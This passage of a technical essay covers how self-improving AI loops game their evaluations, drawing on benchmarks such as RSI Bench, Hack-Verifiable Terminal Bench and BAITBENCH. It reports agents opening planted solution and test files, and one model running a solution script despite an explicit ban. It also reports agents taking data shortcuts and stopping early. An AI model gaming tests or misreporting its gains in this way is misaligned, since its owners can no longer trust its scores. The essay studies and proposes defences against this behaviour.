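"Goodhart-resistant" is accurate only in a narrow sense. The theorem limits how far a measured gain can exceed the true gain on the same kind of audit. That limits the sampling part of the gap between score and goal, but Goodhart's law is mostly about the systematic part. If a shortcut works throughout the audit population, the agent does improve on the audit, and its reward counts as earned under the theorem. Mittal and Gupta acknowledge that the result does not show that the audit covers everything a deployer cares about.

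### RSI Bench as a worked design

*Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes a Scale AI benchmark that gives agents plenty of feedback but hides the final score from them. About 60 researchers contributed its 45 tasks, which cover ten areas of AI development, such as choosing training data or making a model run faster. The agent starts with a working baseline, a validation script it can run any number of times, and up to 12 hours of computing on an H100, a data-centre chip.

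The attempt ends when the agent stops or runs out of time. Only the submission then moves to a clean environment, where a hidden test scores it. If the agent has altered the validation script or left a program running in the background, neither affects the result. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the agent achieved:

100 × (result − baseline) / (best possible result − baseline).

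On one task the baseline solves 11% of the problems, so an agent that solves 74% scores 71.

Each task has to pass eight checks before it enters the benchmark. Scale reruns the baseline to measure how much its hidden score varies, which helps distinguish a real improvement from a lucky run. It also confirms that an unchanged submission counts as invalid. In separate trials, agents try to break the grader instead of solving the task, and Scale treats any working exploit as a defect to repair. Four leading agents then attempt the task three times each, and a model reads the full record of every attempt for signs of rule-breaking. Human reviewers make the final decision.

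A task that changes after review goes through the checks again, because the new version may still be exploitable. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports an audit of 1,860 command-line tasks in which models found exploits in 22%. Fixing one exploit often left another open. For example, one task could be beaten in three separate ways, using fake packages, fake processes or fake program files.

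GPT-6.2 Astra scored 29.7, the highest of the 13 models that Yi and Gosai tested, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 27.4. No model averaged more than 6.2 on tasks about pre-training, in which a model learns from large amounts of data. The theoretical best result may be out of reach, so these scores aren't percentages of what an agent could realistically achieve. For example, no language model can predict real text without error, because the text is partly unpredictable.

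Yi and Gosai say that agents stopped early, tested the wrong ideas and took shortcuts. Their announcement doesn't say how often this happened or compare validation scores with hidden ones. Other evidence of early stopping is mild. R&D World mentions a research agent that declared its project complete seven hours before its six days were up.

*OWE-Bench* (2026) compares models' scores on engineering tasks between the cases provided for development and hidden cases. Thirteen of the 14 models scored 10 to 22 points higher on the provided cases. The other, Google's Argon, scored 35 points higher, and ranked fifth on the provided cases but eighth on the hidden ones. Part of the difference is deliberate, since two of the 21 tasks take their development data from another domain. Without those two, the average difference was 12.3 points.

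### Exploits planted on purpose

A low hidden score can come from cheating or from poor work. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) made one kind of cheating directly observable. They added an "admin" folder containing the reference solution and the tests to each of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, as if someone had left it there by accident. A monitor recorded every access to these files, so nobody had to infer from an agent's reasoning whether it had looked at them.

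Five models were run on every task under five conditions. The table gives the share of completed runs in which the agent opened the files.

| Model | No warning | General warning | Warning about a leak | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
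| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic condition, because an owner can ask an agent not to cheat but can't name a flaw that nobody has found. This warning cut the overall rate from 33% to 18% for the four models other than Gemini. Gemini's rate rose, but the increase is only about 1.6 standard errors and could be due to chance. Even under an explicit ban, GLM-5.2 ran the solution script, reasoning that the rule prohibited only reading the files.

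The rates from runs without a warning are harder to interpret. Roth and colleagues say a note in the folder indicates that agents shouldn't explore it, but the published note only explains what the files are for. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them. An owner would still want to exclude that score, but the model didn't hide where it came from.

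Under the general warning, agents opened the files more often on harder tasks. Half of the first accesses came in the first quarter of a run, so for many agents, opening the files was not a last resort.

The monitor misses any exploit that doesn't touch the folder, so the rates are a lower bound on cheating. They also don't measure a general tendency to cheat. Roth and colleagues tested four of the models on ImpossibleBench as well, where an agent can pass only by violating the specification. Of those four, GLM-5.2 opened the files most often but cheated least on ImpossibleBench.

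Telling agents not to take shortcuts may work less well when the shortcut looks like ordinary work. For *BAITBENCH*, Pradyumna Shyama Prasad and colleagues planted shortcuts in the data of machine-learning tasks. Using one broke no stated rule and raised the public score, but failed on a hidden test. Seven agents took the shortcuts in 57.1% of runs, and instructions to avoid them barely helped. A model can recognise a forbidden folder by its name, but to recognise one of these shortcuts it has to work out that a useful pattern in the data won't hold elsewhere.

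The owner of a loop could plant exploits in a few development tasks and track how often each version of the agent uses them. A rising rate would be an early sign that the agent is learning to look for shortcuts. The rate should not be used to refine or select versions, because a loop rewarded for avoiding the planted exploits may learn to recognise only those.

### Stopping when the score and the audit diverge

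A hidden check can also end a run. Before the run starts, the owner chooses a few rounds at which to measure how much the agent has improved on the proxy and on a stricter audit. If the improvement on the proxy is much larger, the owner stops the loop.

The gain in the loop's own log is unsuitable for this comparison because reuse and selection have inflated it by an unknown amount. For the coding agent, the owner could instead draw 400 fresh tasks at each of rounds 10, 20 and 30, and run both the current version and the last saved version on all of them. The owner would then grade each patch with ordinary tests, followed by a stricter audit, such as hidden tests that combine several features.

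The overstatement is the gain on the ordinary tests minus the audited gain. Suppose the two versions get different audit results on 20% of tasks, and the change on the ordinary tests differs from the change in the audit by one task's worth on 25% of tasks. The standard errors are then √(0.20/400), or 2.2 points, for the audited gain and √(0.25/400), or 2.5 points, for the overstatement. Three checks produce six intervals, two per check. For 95% confidence that all six contain the true values, each must extend 2.64 standard errors either way, which is 5.9 points for the audited gain and 6.6 points for the overstatement. Fresh tasks keep this calculation simple, whereas REUSE must divide its error budget among all possible histories.

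The owner sets two rules before the run:

- Save the current version if the whole interval for the audited gain is above zero.
- Halt and return the last saved version if the whole interval for the overstatement is above 5 points.

The 5-point tolerance allows for a proxy that exaggerates gains but still ranks versions correctly. In this invented run, the check at round 10 compares the agent with the starting version, and later checks compare it with the version saved at round 10.

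| Round | Gain on ordinary tests | Audited gain | Overstatement | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 8 (2.1 to 13.9) | 2 (−4.6 to 8.6) | Save and continue |
| 20 | 7 | 2 (−3.9 to 7.9) | 5 (−1.6 to 11.6) | Continue without saving |
| 30 | 13 | −4 (−9.9 to 1.9) | 17 (10.4 to 23.6) | Halt and return round 10 |

At round 30, the interval for the audited gain includes zero, so the audit doesn't establish that the agent became worse. A stopping rule that required proof of harm would have let the loop continue. But the ordinary tests and the audit clearly diverge, since the ordinary tests show a large gain that doesn't appear in the audit.

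The result at round 20 shows the limits of a check this size. With 400 tasks per check, the rule would halt the loop half the time if the true overstatement were about 11.6 points. To detect an overstatement of 8 points equally often, each check would need about 1,900 tasks. Even with 400, the three checks add 2,400 attempts to the 6,000 that the loop uses to evaluate one candidate per round for 30 rounds.

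After a halt, the same figures help identify the cause. If a large gain in the loop's log disappears on fresh tasks graded by the ordinary tests, the loop has benefited from luck or memorised its evaluation set, and the owner needs more or newer tasks. If the gain remains on fresh tasks but disappears in the audit, the ordinary tests reward the wrong thing, and the owner has to change the grader before restarting.

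The audit has now influenced the run, so it is no longer a sealed test. The owner saved the round-10 version because its audited gain was high, so the 8-point estimate is probably a little too high. An unbiased final figure requires one more batch of tasks that played no part in any decision.

### What the audit misses too

The audit and proxy scores diverge only if the two measures fail in different ways. A shortcut that also works on the hidden test, such as choosing the most common answer, raises both scores. BAITBENCH's hidden tests catch its shortcuts because the designers planted those shortcuts and knew where they would fail. The owner of a real loop has no list of its shortcuts and where they fail. Auditing with tasks from another source, a different grader or people who see the finished work makes a shared flaw less likely but can't rule one out.

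Some goals have no test. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) surveyed 45 self-improving systems and found that 69% improve against a target that a machine can check, such as a test suite or an answer key. The paper concludes that such gains show only "benchmark-bound" capability. The coding agent's owner may care whether teams can still understand and modify the agent's code two years later, which no audit at round 30 can measure. The owner would have to ask the teams long after the loop had ended, and could use their answers only to choose better tests for a later run.
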